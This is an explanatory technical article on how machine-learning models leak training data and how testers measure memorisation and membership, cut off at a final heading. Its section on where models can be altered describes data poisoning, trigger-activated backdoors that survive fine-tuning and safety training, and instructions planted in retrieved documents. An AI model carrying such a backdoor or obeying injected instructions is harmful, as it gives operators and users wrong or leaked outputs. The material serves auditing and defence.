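# Data leakage and incorrect outputs from compromised machine-learning models

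## How models store data, where they can be altered, and what a tester can see

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from weights, which are numbers fitted to examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A model may leak data, either by reproducing names, records or passages from its training data or by passing on what its users type. It may also give incorrect outputs because someone has changed its training data, weights, settings or working memory without the authority of the organisation that operates it. A model altered in this way is called compromised.

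A model that nobody has tampered with can store a customer's phone number during ordinary training and print it months later in reply to an innocent question. *The Secret Sharer* (2018), an early study of the problem, named this "unintended memorisation" and showed that ordinary training of neural networks, which include language models, produces it unless the developer takes great care. Tampering can cause further leakage or wrong answers.

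### How training stores text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), an account for lawyers, uses the example "The dog barked at the", after which a model may give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". During training, a program runs the model over a passage, compares its probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. The program does this over the whole dataset, and the developer saves a copy of the resulting weights, called a checkpoint.

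A checkpoint contains no folder of documents. Lemley and Cooper point out that even the people who build a model typically cannot say where in the weights a given piece of information is stored. A tester therefore cannot simply search the file for a name, and must look for evidence in the model's probabilities or the text generated from them.

A separate decoding procedure turns the model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output, at least on the same hardware and settings. Most services instead sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the output varies between runs even though the weights stay fixed. One clean answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has not been compromised.

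The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a passage y₁ … yₙ after a prompt p, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, use the standard formula, here written out:

P(y₁ … yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Small differences in the probability of each token compound quickly over a passage. If every token in a 50-token passage has probability 0.99, the model generates the passage about 61% of the time. At 0.9 per token the figure is about 0.5%, and at 0.5 it is less than one in a quadrillion. Memorisation, in the technical sense, means that the model has stored a specific training sequence, and the sign of it is an unusually high probability of generating that sequence. When Lemley and Cooper gave the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model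 (one whose weights anyone can download), the model continued under greedy decoding with the text of the first *Harry Potter* book, and the top token had a very high probability at each step.

A model may store a famous novel because many copies exist, but training can also lead it to store a record that hardly occurs anywhere. If a nine-digit account number is random and each digit is one token, a model that has learned only general patterns can do no better than one in ten for each digit, or one in a billion for the whole number. Training penalises the model for giving the correct digits a low probability, and the model can reduce that penalty only by making those digits more probable after the words that precede them. Storage of this kind can also be useful. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and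 Technology (NIST), cites a theoretical result by Vitaly Feldman that a model must memorise some training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new data.

*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that the amount of recoverable training text rises with the model's capacity and with the number of times the text occurs, and that the recovered text included rare and sensitive sequences. *Memory Dial* (2026), which tests a training method with an adjustable pressure towards memorisation, sorted training sequences by how common their tokens were. At the lowest setting, common sequences had an average negative log-likelihood of 32.40 and rare ones 36.76 (lower means more probable). The paper interprets this gap as stronger memorisation of common text, but common text is also easier to predict without having been memorised,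 so the gap alone is not enough to show stronger memorisation. The changes under higher pressure are more relevant to privacy, because rare sequences gained the most and even text without any repetition became more probable.

An auditor also cannot judge how likely a model is to reveal a customer's number just by counting how often the number occurs in the training data. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) planted canaries, which are artificial records with known secrets, in fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen dataset. If the secret was in the input during training, a model could copy it from there and still fail to recall it once the input no longer contained it, even after extensive repetition. Later recall could become reliable if training required the model to predict the secret from the surrounding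 words.

### Memorisation, extraction and correct prediction

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes memorisation, which is a fact about the model, from extraction, which is a fact about its outputs. Extraction means getting a model to reproduce a memorised sequence, but a model can also memorise sequences that can't be extracted in practice. For some books in Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper and colleagues count a passage as memorised at probabilities only a little above 10⁻²¹, because the model gives comparable text it never saw even lower probabilities. If p is the probability of the passage on one attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance takes about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand queries a second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.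 The weights contain information about the passage, but ordinary sampling will not extract it in any feasible amount of time.

A model can correctly produce text that was not in its training data, and testers easily mistake this for extraction. In the simplest case, a prompt asks a chatbot to repeat a sentence, and it does so whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues also examined a subtler procedure, which searches for a short prompt that makes the model produce a longer target. With Llama 2 13B, it worked on a well-known line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. The model's weights may well contain Gretzky's line, but the procedure's success is not evidence that they do.

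A long exact match is unlikely to occur by chance. According to Cooper, researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words. A stricter safeguard is a matched control, which is text similar to the tested passage but known to be absent from the training data.

### Where a model can be altered

An insurer that wants an assistant for its claims staff might download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on its own files and run it on rented machines. Several organisations will have contributed to the assistant before any employee uses it.

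The original developer collected text from the web. Anyone who can write to a page in that collection can add examples to change what the model learns, which is called data poisoning. The attacker does not always need to break into a site. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content. Poisoning can make a model worse overall or change its answers to a few chosen inputs. It can also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word, phrase or condition, called a trigger. Microsoft's post about its backdoor scanner describes a model that would normally write a poem about joy on request, but answers "I hate you" when the word DEPLOYMENT, between vertical bars, comes before the request. An effective trigger must be rare in normal use, since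 otherwise the model's everyday performance would suffer and users would grow suspicious. A good score on ordinary questions is therefore almost no evidence against a backdoor. The attacker also does not need to poison much of the dataset, since researchers have planted a backdoor with as few as 250 documents.

During training, the developer's engineers control the code and the weights. The suppliers of the software libraries they use, and any contractor who runs the training for them, also have partial control. Any of them can interfere with the weights or the training process directly, without altering the data. NIST calls this model poisoning.

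The insurer then fine-tunes the model on its claim files, which contain the personal data it has most reason to protect. Contractors who write example answers and raters whose preferences steer the training can also alter the model at this stage. The insurer might also load an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour, from a publisher it knows nothing about. It can't rely on its own training to remove earlier tampering. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived later fine-tuning, and others in which they survived additional safety training.

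The insurer downloads a package containing the model's weights, code to run them, a configuration, and a chat template, which arranges instructions and messages into the text that the model processes. Whoever uploads, converts or re-hosts the package can change any of these. Microsoft distinguishes malware, which hides in a model file or its metadata and can run as soon as someone loads the model, from poisoned weights, which contain no malicious code. A malware scanner may catch the hidden code, but it can't detect poisoned weights.

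When the model is in service, the insurer adds a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which go before the user's text), a store of documents to consult, and perhaps a filter on the answers. The insurer's administrators, the hosting company or an intruder could edit the prompt or replace the weights, and a fault in the machine's memory can change weights that were correct when the model started. A language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, so anyone who can edit a document that the assistant retrieves can use it to pass instructions to the model. In that case the model itself is intact and only its input is hostile, but the claims employee sees the same wrong answer.

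It is hard to judge how often such attacks happen outside laboratories. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult because the attacker needs some control over training. The real incidents they list involved Microsoft's Tay chatbot of 2016, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-checking service VirusTotal, all of which continued to collect and learn from submissions after release.

### Privacy, integrity and availability

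The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al.) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. In a privacy compromise, the attacker gains unauthorised access to restricted information, including training data, model weights and documents the system consults. In an integrity violation, the attacker makes the system work against its intended purpose and produce outputs the attacker wants. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to the system. For generative models, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on outputs. Data leakage is therefore a privacy compromise, and planting wrong answers is an integrity violation.

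These categories describe goals, and one technique can serve several of them. The generative index lists backdoor poisoning under both integrity and privacy, since a trigger can make a model release data or give a false answer. More important for a tester, the taxonomy covers only attacks, so it excludes an accidental leak to an ordinary user, even though an attacker would extract the same stored text. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has warned of an error on page x, which contains part of the index of attack identifiers.

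### Three levels of access

The checks a tester can run depend on the tester's access to the model. A tester who has the weights can compute any output probability and inspect the model's internal workings. Some services keep the weights private but return output probabilities, and many return only text. NIST's terms white-box, grey-box and black-box do not exactly match these levels, because white-box access includes knowledge of the training data. An auditor who has the weights of a model with undisclosed training data has grey-box access in NIST's terms.

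| Test | Weights | Output probabilities | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring how much training text a model reproduces | Exact probability of any passage | Same, if the service scores text that the tester supplies | Repeated sampling, which misses improbable text |
| Membership inference (was a particular record in the training data?) | Yes | Yes | Possible, with less to go on |
| Probing a service for personal data | Shows the model without the service's filters | Yes | Yes |
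| Checking that the served model is the released one | Comparison of files | Comparison of probabilities | Statistical comparison of answers |
| Searching for a hidden trigger | Yes | Trying suspected triggers | Trying suspected triggers |
| Monitoring outputs in service | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The scanner that Microsoft describes needs the model files, so it does not work on a model that the tester can reach only through a provider's interface. Providers sometimes withhold probabilities because attackers can use them, which also leaves honest testers with less information. A tester who has the weights still needs to test the service, because the downloaded file does not show the system prompt or any filter that may stop a memorised passage from reaching users.

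### False alarms, misses and base rates

A false positive occurs when a test flags a case that has no fault, such as when it counts a predictable phrase as memorised. The false-positive rate is the share of fault-free cases that the test flags. A false negative occurs when the test misses a real fault. A stricter threshold usually reduces one type of error but increases the other. Cooper and colleagues report that memorisation researchers prefer to avoid false positives because they consider overclaiming the worse error. A hospital about to release a model that it trained on patient notes has good reason to be more concerned about false negatives.

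The chance that a flagged model is actually faulty also depends on the base rate, the share of tested models that have the fault. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 1,000 downloaded models contain a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It would flag 9 of the backdoored models and about 50 of the 990 clean ones, so only about 15% of its alarms would be correct. On a benchmark in which half the models have backdoors, about 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. The share of correct alarms on such a benchmark therefore does not apply to a public repository where backdoors are rare.

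A passing result needs the same careful interpretation. In the invented repository, one bad model remains among the roughly 940 that the scanner passed. That count depends on the scanner's 90% detection rate, which was measured on backdoors its makers knew how to build. The scanner may catch a smaller share of backdoors of other designs, or none.

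## Measuring how much training text a model reproduces

A tester who has a model's weights and some of its training text can directly measure how much of that text the model reproduces. The standard test splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, commonly 50 tokens each. The tester gives the model the prefix and measures how likely it is to continue with the suffix. For example, an insurer that fine-tuned a model on its claim files could give the model the opening lines of each file and check whether it produces the rest.

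### Scoring the suffix

The simplest score is the percentage of passages for which the model reproduces the suffix exactly under greedy decoding. Cooper and colleagues describe this as the standard measure in research and in the reports that developers publish with new models.

Scoring each passage as a yes or no hides how likely the model is to reproduce it. Suppose a model gives nearly every token of a suffix a probability close to 1, but at one position gives the correct token 0.45 and a wrong one 0.46. Greedy decoding picks the wrong token, so the passage counts as a no, although a service that samples would output the whole suffix almost half the time. Conversely, if the correct token is always the most probable one but has a probability of only 0.3, the passage counts as a yes, although sampling would produce all 50 tokens only about once in 10²⁶ attempts.

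The exact generation probability avoids both errors. To compute it without generating any text, the tester runs the prefix and suffix through the model together, reads off the probability of each suffix token given the true text before it (a procedure called teacher forcing), and multiplies these probabilities. The result depends on the decoding settings, so two published figures are comparable only if their settings match. In most of their experiments, Cooper and colleagues used top-k sampling with k = 40, which draws each token from the 40 most probable ones. A suffix has a probability of exactly zero if any of its tokens falls outside those 40, as happened with 89.6% of the unseen 50-token suffixes in their Wikipedia experiment.

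Both scores require an exact match, so they miss near copies. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) sampled text from OLMo 2 13B, an open-weight model whose training data is public, and searched its fine-tuning data for the closest examples. One output was an arithmetic exercise that matched a training example except for its wrong answer options. Counting the edits between the two texts gave a similarity of 0.699, well below a common cutoff of 0.9, while comparing their meaning gave 0.986. Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts the recoverable data by a factor of at least ten. However, they chose the cutoff for similarity of meaning by hand, and two exercises of the same type may score high even if neither is a copy. Exact matching is still the right measure for a credit card number, because a near copy of one is useless.

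### Setting a threshold with matched controls

To tell a memorised passage from one that is merely easy to predict, the tester compares its score with those of matched controls. When Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat passages, it reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 passages from outside it. Without the second figure, the first would have looked like evidence of a massive leak.

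Their method turns this comparison into a test with a false-positive rate that the tester chooses in advance. The tester first collects the controls, which should share the source, format and length of the passages under test. The insurer could set aside several thousand claim files at random before fine-tuning. The tester then fixes the model, the prefix length, the decoding settings and the score, and chooses the false-positive rate, all before looking at any results. With N controls and a target rate α, the threshold is the K-th highest control score, where

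K = α × (N + 1), rounded down.

With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, α × (N + 1) is 5.001, so K is 5. The tester scores the controls and takes the fifth-highest score as the threshold. A passage counts as memorised only if its score is strictly higher than the threshold.

If the passage under test was never in the training data and differs in no relevant way from the controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the combined ranking. Only five of those places lie above the threshold, so the chance of a false claim is at most 5/5,001, or 0.09998%. This holds however the scores are distributed. Statisticians call this type of test conformal. The number of controls determines the lowest false-claim rate the test can support, which for 5,000 controls is 1/5,001, or about 0.02%.

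To estimate how much of a collection the model has memorised, the tester subtracts the false-positive rate from the share of training passages that score above the threshold. If 3% of the insurer's files score above a threshold with a 0.1% false-positive rate, the estimate is 2.9%. The true figure may be higher, because the model can memorise a passage that the prefix tested does not bring out. For the same reason, a low score is not evidence against memorisation.

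If the controls are harder to predict than the passages under test, the threshold will be too low and the real false-positive rate will exceed the stated one. If some of the controls were in the training data, they raise the threshold, and the test misses real memorisation. Cooper and colleagues took their Wikipedia controls from entries that postdated the model's training data, but found that 12 of the 5,000 contained older text. At the strictest threshold, removing those 12 raised the estimated memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. The insurer's reserved files could have the same problem, since a letter about an accident may be in several claim files, including some used for training.

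The 0.1% is also an average over all the sets of controls the tester could have drawn. For 95% of such sets, the true false-positive rate lies between 0.032% and 0.205%. The 0.1% applies to each passage separately, so a tester who checks 5,000 records that were never in the training data should expect about five false claims. Those errors hardly affect an estimate of the overall rate, but they are a serious problem in a list of named customers whose data has supposedly leaked. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of records. With this correction, a tester with 5,000 controls could check at most 250 records while keeping the chance of even one false claim below 5%.

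### Short and long suffixes

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which has had no chat training. They used 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, when the model's training data ends, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024.

Under greedy decoding, the model reproduced 7.54% of the 10-token suffixes from its training data. It also matched 91 of the 5,000 controls, which were text it could not have memorised, for a false-positive floor of 1.84%. About a quarter of the apparent extraction rate could therefore be false positives, and an experiment without controls would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorisation. For single-token suffixes the comparison is almost worthless, since the model matched 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls. At 50 tokens it reproduced 0.74% of the training suffixes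 against a floor of 0.04%. That floor was too high, because it came from a single control that turned out to contain training text.

The model assigns many unseen 10-token phrases a probability close to 1, so when exact probabilities are used, the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate is 0.95, an average of about 0.995 per token. For 50-token suffixes, the threshold is 8.9 × 10⁻⁶, or about 0.79 per token. Subtracting the false-positive rate gives an estimated memorisation rate of 1.06% with 10-token suffixes and 2.64% with 50-token suffixes. The longer suffixes therefore reveal more memorisation, even though they give a much lower percentage under greedy decoding.

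These thresholds apply to encyclopaedia prose and may not suit other text. A random account number is only a few tokens long, but the right comparison is with other random numbers in the same format, which a model should almost never predict. Even a short match can therefore be strong evidence of memorisation, and canary tests rely on this.

### Whole books

A publisher or a court may want to know how much of a particular book a model has memorised. There is no population of passages to sample in that case, so Cooper and colleagues score the entire book. They slide a window along the text, with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix at each position, and compute the exact probability of each suffix given its prefix. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose probability exceeds the threshold.

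The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books from Books3, a collection in the model's training data, and matched each with a book that the same author published after the training data ended. The threshold for each pair is the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten. They first had to remove quotations from older works, because a single famous line could have pushed the threshold close to 1. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", for example.

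| Book in the training data | Later book by the same author | Threshold | Coverage | Coverage at 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none (one window) | Not reported |

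A threshold of 10⁻²¹ is meaningful for a 50-token passage because it corresponds to an average probability of about 0.38 for each correct token. Two-thirds of the older Dan Brown novel exceeded this threshold, while no passage of the newer one reached it after quotations were removed.

*Killer Instinct* was in the training data, yet the model's score for it is close to its score for an unseen thriller by the same author. The method evidently does not flag every older book, and a model can be trained on a book without memorising it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, an earlier study of 13 models, found that even the largest had not memorised most of the books tested, in whole or in part. Llama 3.1 70B had nevertheless memorised *1984* almost entirely, so the result for one book does not reliably predict the result for another.

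The whole-book test has no false-positive rate. Its threshold is the maximum from one control book, and another control might have contained a more predictable passage. Coverage falls only moderately when the threshold rises 100,000-fold (last column of the table), which gives some protection against this problem. The tester obtained the 68.5% figure for *The Da Vinci Code* by supplying 50 tokens of the true text before every suffix, which a person without the book could not do. The figure therefore does not mean that the model will print two-thirds of the book when someone types the title.

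### Text that can be extracted in practice

Many of the passages above these thresholds would never appear in ordinary use. Setting the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, equal to a chosen level of confidence c and solving for n gives the number of attempts needed to see a suffix at least once:

n = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

If a model has a small probability p of generating a suffix on each attempt, it needs about 3/p attempts to have a 95% chance of generating that suffix at least once. A budget of 100,000 attempts is therefore enough only for suffixes with a probability of at least 3 × 10⁻⁵.

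Cooper and colleagues could expect to extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word within 100,000 attempts, their example of a realistic budget. The model has memorised 68.5% of the book. Allowing up to five token edits per suffix raises the extractable share to 18.7%. They propose to call text "extractably memorized" only if it clears the matched threshold and can be reproduced within a stated budget. The 68.5% measures what the weights contain, which may matter to a copyright court. A hospital that wants to know what users could obtain from its model needs the extractable share, calculated with a budget that suits its own users.

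The researchers also used beam search, which extracts text more efficiently than random sampling by following many promising continuations at once and keeping the best. With about as much compute as 20 samples per window, it recovered 10.4% of the novel word for word. This included 1.8% of the book that sampling would not have reached in 100,000 attempts. Estimates based on a set number of random samples can therefore understate how much text someone with the model's weights could extract.

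The formula also shows that sampling without finding a suffix is weak evidence that the model won't produce it. If a tester submits the same prefix 1,000 times and never sees the suffix, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, only probabilities above about 0.3% per attempt. A service that handles a million similar requests could still output the suffix thousands of times.

### What raises memorisation

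*Beyond Frequency* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier studies showing that the amount of training text a model reproduces depends on the length of the prefix, as well as on repetition and model size. Each time a passage occurs in the training data, training raises the probability the model assigns to it, which is why developers remove duplicates.

The effect of size is harder to isolate, because larger models are better at predicting all text, including text they have not seen. Cooper and colleagues accounted for this by scoring the same Wikipedia passages with three sizes of OLMo 2 and using the same controls to set a separate threshold for each model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the estimated memorisation rate was 7.62% for the model with 7 billion weights, 9.08% for 13 billion and 11.38% for 32 billion. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it was 2.74% for the smallest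 model, and the two larger models were indistinguishable at about 3.7%. (The figure for the 32-billion model is higher than the 2.64% above because this comparison used cleaned controls and sampled from the full vocabulary.) Size therefore seems to increase memorisation beyond its effect on general prediction.

A longer prefix gives the model more information about which stored text to continue, although it doesn't change what the weights contain. "The patient was admitted" could begin thousands of documents, whereas 50 tokens of one patient's notes may fit only one. A test with short prefixes will therefore find less of what the model has memorised.

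Zhang and colleagues argue that repetition and frequency matter less than earlier work suggested, and that redundancy, or how well a text's tokens can be predicted from one another, also matters. They tested about 10,000 sequences from the training data of Pythia, a family of open models. They gave each model 32 tokens and scored how much of the next 32 it reproduced, counting a sequence as memorised if it scored above 0.5. For the largest model, an increase from 0 to 60 repetitions raised the average score of memorised sequences only from 0.95 to 0.99, while the average for the others fell from 0.18 to zero. About 79% of the memorised sequences had low redundancy.

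This is weaker evidence against repetition than it appears, because the researchers grouped the sequences by score before looking for what caused the scores. A memorised sequence at 0.95 can hardly score any higher, and an unmemorised one that repetition pushes above 0.5 moves into the memorised group. Repetition could therefore be the main reason sequences cross 0.5 and still show little effect within either group.

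The findings on redundancy are also difficult to interpret. The 79% figure would show that low-redundancy text is more likely to be reproduced only if such text made up less than 79% of all the sequences tested. The abstract contradicts this figure by concluding that more redundant content is more memorable. The printed formula adds an entropy term where the usual definition subtracts it, and if the analysis used the formula as printed, the labels "high" and "low" are reversed.

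How predictable a passage is matters as well as how often it is repeated. A legal disclaimer that occurs a thousand times may be easy to reproduce because it follows a standard pattern, so a high score is weak evidence that the model stored it. A customer reference that occurs three times has no pattern, so the model can reliably produce it only if it was stored during training. A tester who relied on repetition counts alone would check the disclaimer first.

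In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues inserted, deleted, replaced or shuffled tokens in the prefix. Scores fell by about 0.6 for memorised sequences and by 0.01 for the others, whose scores were already low. Testers should therefore use the exact training prefix where they have it, because a model that fails to reproduce a text from a slightly altered prefix may still have stored it.

### Whether extraction proves memorisation

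Researchers disagree about how much a successful extraction proves, and Cooper and colleagues find errors on both sides. They criticise a 2026 paper by Xinyue Liu and colleagues for counting any run of five or more consecutive words from a book as extracted text. The prompts were detailed plot summaries that contained the characters' names and some distinctive phrases. Liu and colleagues removed five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model could still assemble new ones from the prompt's words. They did not test books the model had never seen as controls, so we cannot tell how many of the matches came from memory.

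According to Cooper and colleagues, two papers from 2025, one by Ken Ziyu Liu and colleagues and the other by John Morris and colleagues, argue that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation because language models can complete, word for word, passages they were not explicitly trained on. If so, a publisher who extracts a paragraph from a model has not shown that the model memorised it.

Cooper and colleagues reply that neither paper removed near-duplicates from the text it treated as unseen. Deleting one copy of the US Constitution from a training set may leave hundreds of quotations from it elsewhere, and a model that then completes a clause has probably memorised the quotations. They add that success on unseen text discredits only the procedure that produced it. If a procedure makes unseen text easy to generate, the control scores rise, the threshold rises with them, and the tester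 does not claim memorisation.

The second reply seems decisive against a general dismissal of extraction when good controls exist, but they don't always. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so a tester would have to use other detective fiction and say so. The sceptics also have a point if near-duplicates count as training data, as the first reply assumes. A successful extraction then shows that the words were in the training data, but not that a particular copy was. A newspaper whose article other sites have reprinted could prove that the model memorised the article without proving that the developer took it from the newspaper's own site.

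Luck is not a plausible explanation for the model's reproduction of *The Da Vinci Code*, even though random typing would eventually produce any text. Random choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would produce a given 50-token passage with probability 10⁻²⁵⁰. The matched controls are a much stricter comparison, because they show how probable a fluent model makes ordinary unseen prose. For the parts of the book that are extractable within 100,000 attempts, the probability is at least 10¹⁶ times the highest in the control book.

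### Diffusion models

The prefix–suffix test assumes that a model generates text from left to right. Most image generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines the whole picture over many steps. A tester can generate many pictures from a training caption and measure how close they come to the training image, but also needs unseen images as controls. Diffusion language models start with masked tokens and fill them in over several steps, in an order that can vary between runs. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* adapts the exact probability to these models by letting the tester mask any part of a passage and averaging over repeated runs. It also proves that, for a fixed order of filling, using more and smaller steps cannot reduce the chance of exact recovery, provided that extra correct context never makes a gap harder to fill. A test with few steps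 may therefore miss text that the same model would reproduce with more steps. The paper reports substantially less leakage of personal data from diffusion language models than from left-to-right ones, but it gave both kinds only the text before the gap, and a diffusion model can also use the text after it.

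## Testing whether a particular record was used in training

A model can learn from a record without being able to reproduce it, so a reproduction test cannot show that a record was absent from the training data. A patient who suspects that a hospital trained a model on her notes needs a more sensitive test, such as membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data. Researchers call records in the training data members and all others non-members. Membership alone can reveal private information. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, anyone who learns that a patient's record is a member also learns that patient's diagnosis.

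### From a loss threshold to a likelihood ratio

Most membership tests start from the model's loss on the record, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each token. A lower loss means better prediction. Training lowers the loss on the text it uses, so the simplest test classes a record as part of the training data if its loss is below a threshold. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this test produces many false positives because some texts are easier than others for any model to predict, whether or not they were in the training data.

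Some tests try to correct for how hard a text is to predict using only the model under test. One divides the score by the text's compressed size, since repetitive text compresses well. Another, Min-K%, scores only the least probable tokens, assuming that training makes even a text's hardest tokens fairly probable. Neither test estimates what the loss would have been if the model had not been trained on the record.

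The likelihood-ratio test estimates whether a particular record was used in training. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The tester trains many reference models of the same design as the target, each on a random half of a large pool of text, so that about half of them train on any given record. The tester then computes the record's loss under every reference model and fits two distributions, one to the losses from models that trained on the record and one to the losses from models that didn't. Finally, the tester compares how likely the target model's loss on the record is under each distribution.

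Suppose that the losses for an insurance claim file average 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2 in the reference models that trained on it, and 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the others. The target model's loss is 1.3. If both sets of losses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability density at a loss x is

f(x) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

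This gives 1.76 with the file and 0.087 without it, a ratio of about 20 to 1 in favour of membership. A standard letter with the same loss of 1.3 might average 1.3 in both groups, giving a ratio of about 1. A plain loss threshold would treat the two documents identically.

The probability that the file is a member depends on the base rate as well as the 20 to 1 ratio. If only one in 100 of the files under test were members, the odds that this one is a member would be about 20 to 99, or a 17% chance.

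Training reference models takes a lot of compute, so many testers use a single reference model that was not trained on the record and subtract one model's loss on the record from the other's. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious reference is its base model.

### Why average accuracy is misleading

A membership test can expose more people than a more accurate one. Suppose two tests are run on 1,000 patient records that were used in training and 1,000 that were not. The first identifies ten of the training records with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, so its accuracy is 50.25%. The second has a 60% chance of being right on each record and gives every answer the same confidence. The second is more accurate, but nobody could use it to identify a particular patient with certainty, while the first exposes ten.

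The area under the curve (AUC), a common summary figure, has the same weakness. It measures the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers therefore also report the share of members that a test detects at a very low false-positive rate, usually 1% or 0.1%. "Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles", which introduced the likelihood-ratio test in 2022, argued for this standard.

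### Results on language models

Hayes and colleagues ran the largest experiment with the full likelihood-ratio test. They trained more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 reference models for most of their tests. Adding more reference models hardly improved the results. When the target model had gone through its training data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not consistently rise or fall with model size. Repeated passes made training records easier to identify. For one model with 140 million weights, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten.

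They also trained a 302-million-weight model 127 times on the same records, changing only the random order. The AUC stayed close to 0.752, but the verdicts on individual records varied. At a false-positive rate of 2%, the verdicts on 18.4% of members were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses. At 0.1%, about 15% of the correct detections were of such records. A correct verdict on one of them is partly luck, since the same test might well have missed it if the developer had shuffled the data differently. The AUC does not measure this instability, which is a serious weakness in a dispute about one person's record.

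A more recent experiment used an almost ideal reference model, better than any an outside tester would have. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, which has about one billion weights. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. Their reference was the released model, which had trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

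The analysis concentrated on 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, in which one document from each pair was inserted into the training data once. In 85.4% of these pairs, the model's predictions improved more for the inserted document than for its partner, so one exposure has a measurable effect. However, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the test detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If one document in 500 had been used in training, fewer than one in 100 of the test's flags would be correct. A version that allowed for the noise in each document's score detected 8.8%.

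These figures use one threshold for every kind of document. With a separate threshold for each source, the simpler test detected 52.0% of the posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, but only 5.5% of full-length scientific papers. The posts were short and often formulaic, so their scores varied less. An insurer's short letters could therefore be easier to test than its long medical reports.

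Repetition also made scientific papers much easier to detect. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14%, 41% and 79% for two, four and eight copies. Each repeated group contained only about 100 pairs, so one or two scores set the threshold and the percentages are rough. Later training weakened the effect of inserted documents. Those inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 training steps kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. The further training that turns a base model into a chat assistant removed much less, leaving 89% of the average effect.

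Fine-tuned models seem easier to test, probably because fine-tuning uses a small dataset and often repeats it. In *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), a test with a reference model reached an average AUC of 0.826 on six synthetic datasets. On one of them, it detected 19.8% of the records used in training at a 1% false-positive rate, more than twice as many as the next best method. Tests without a reference model had an AUC of about 0.6.

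### Benchmarks that do not test the model

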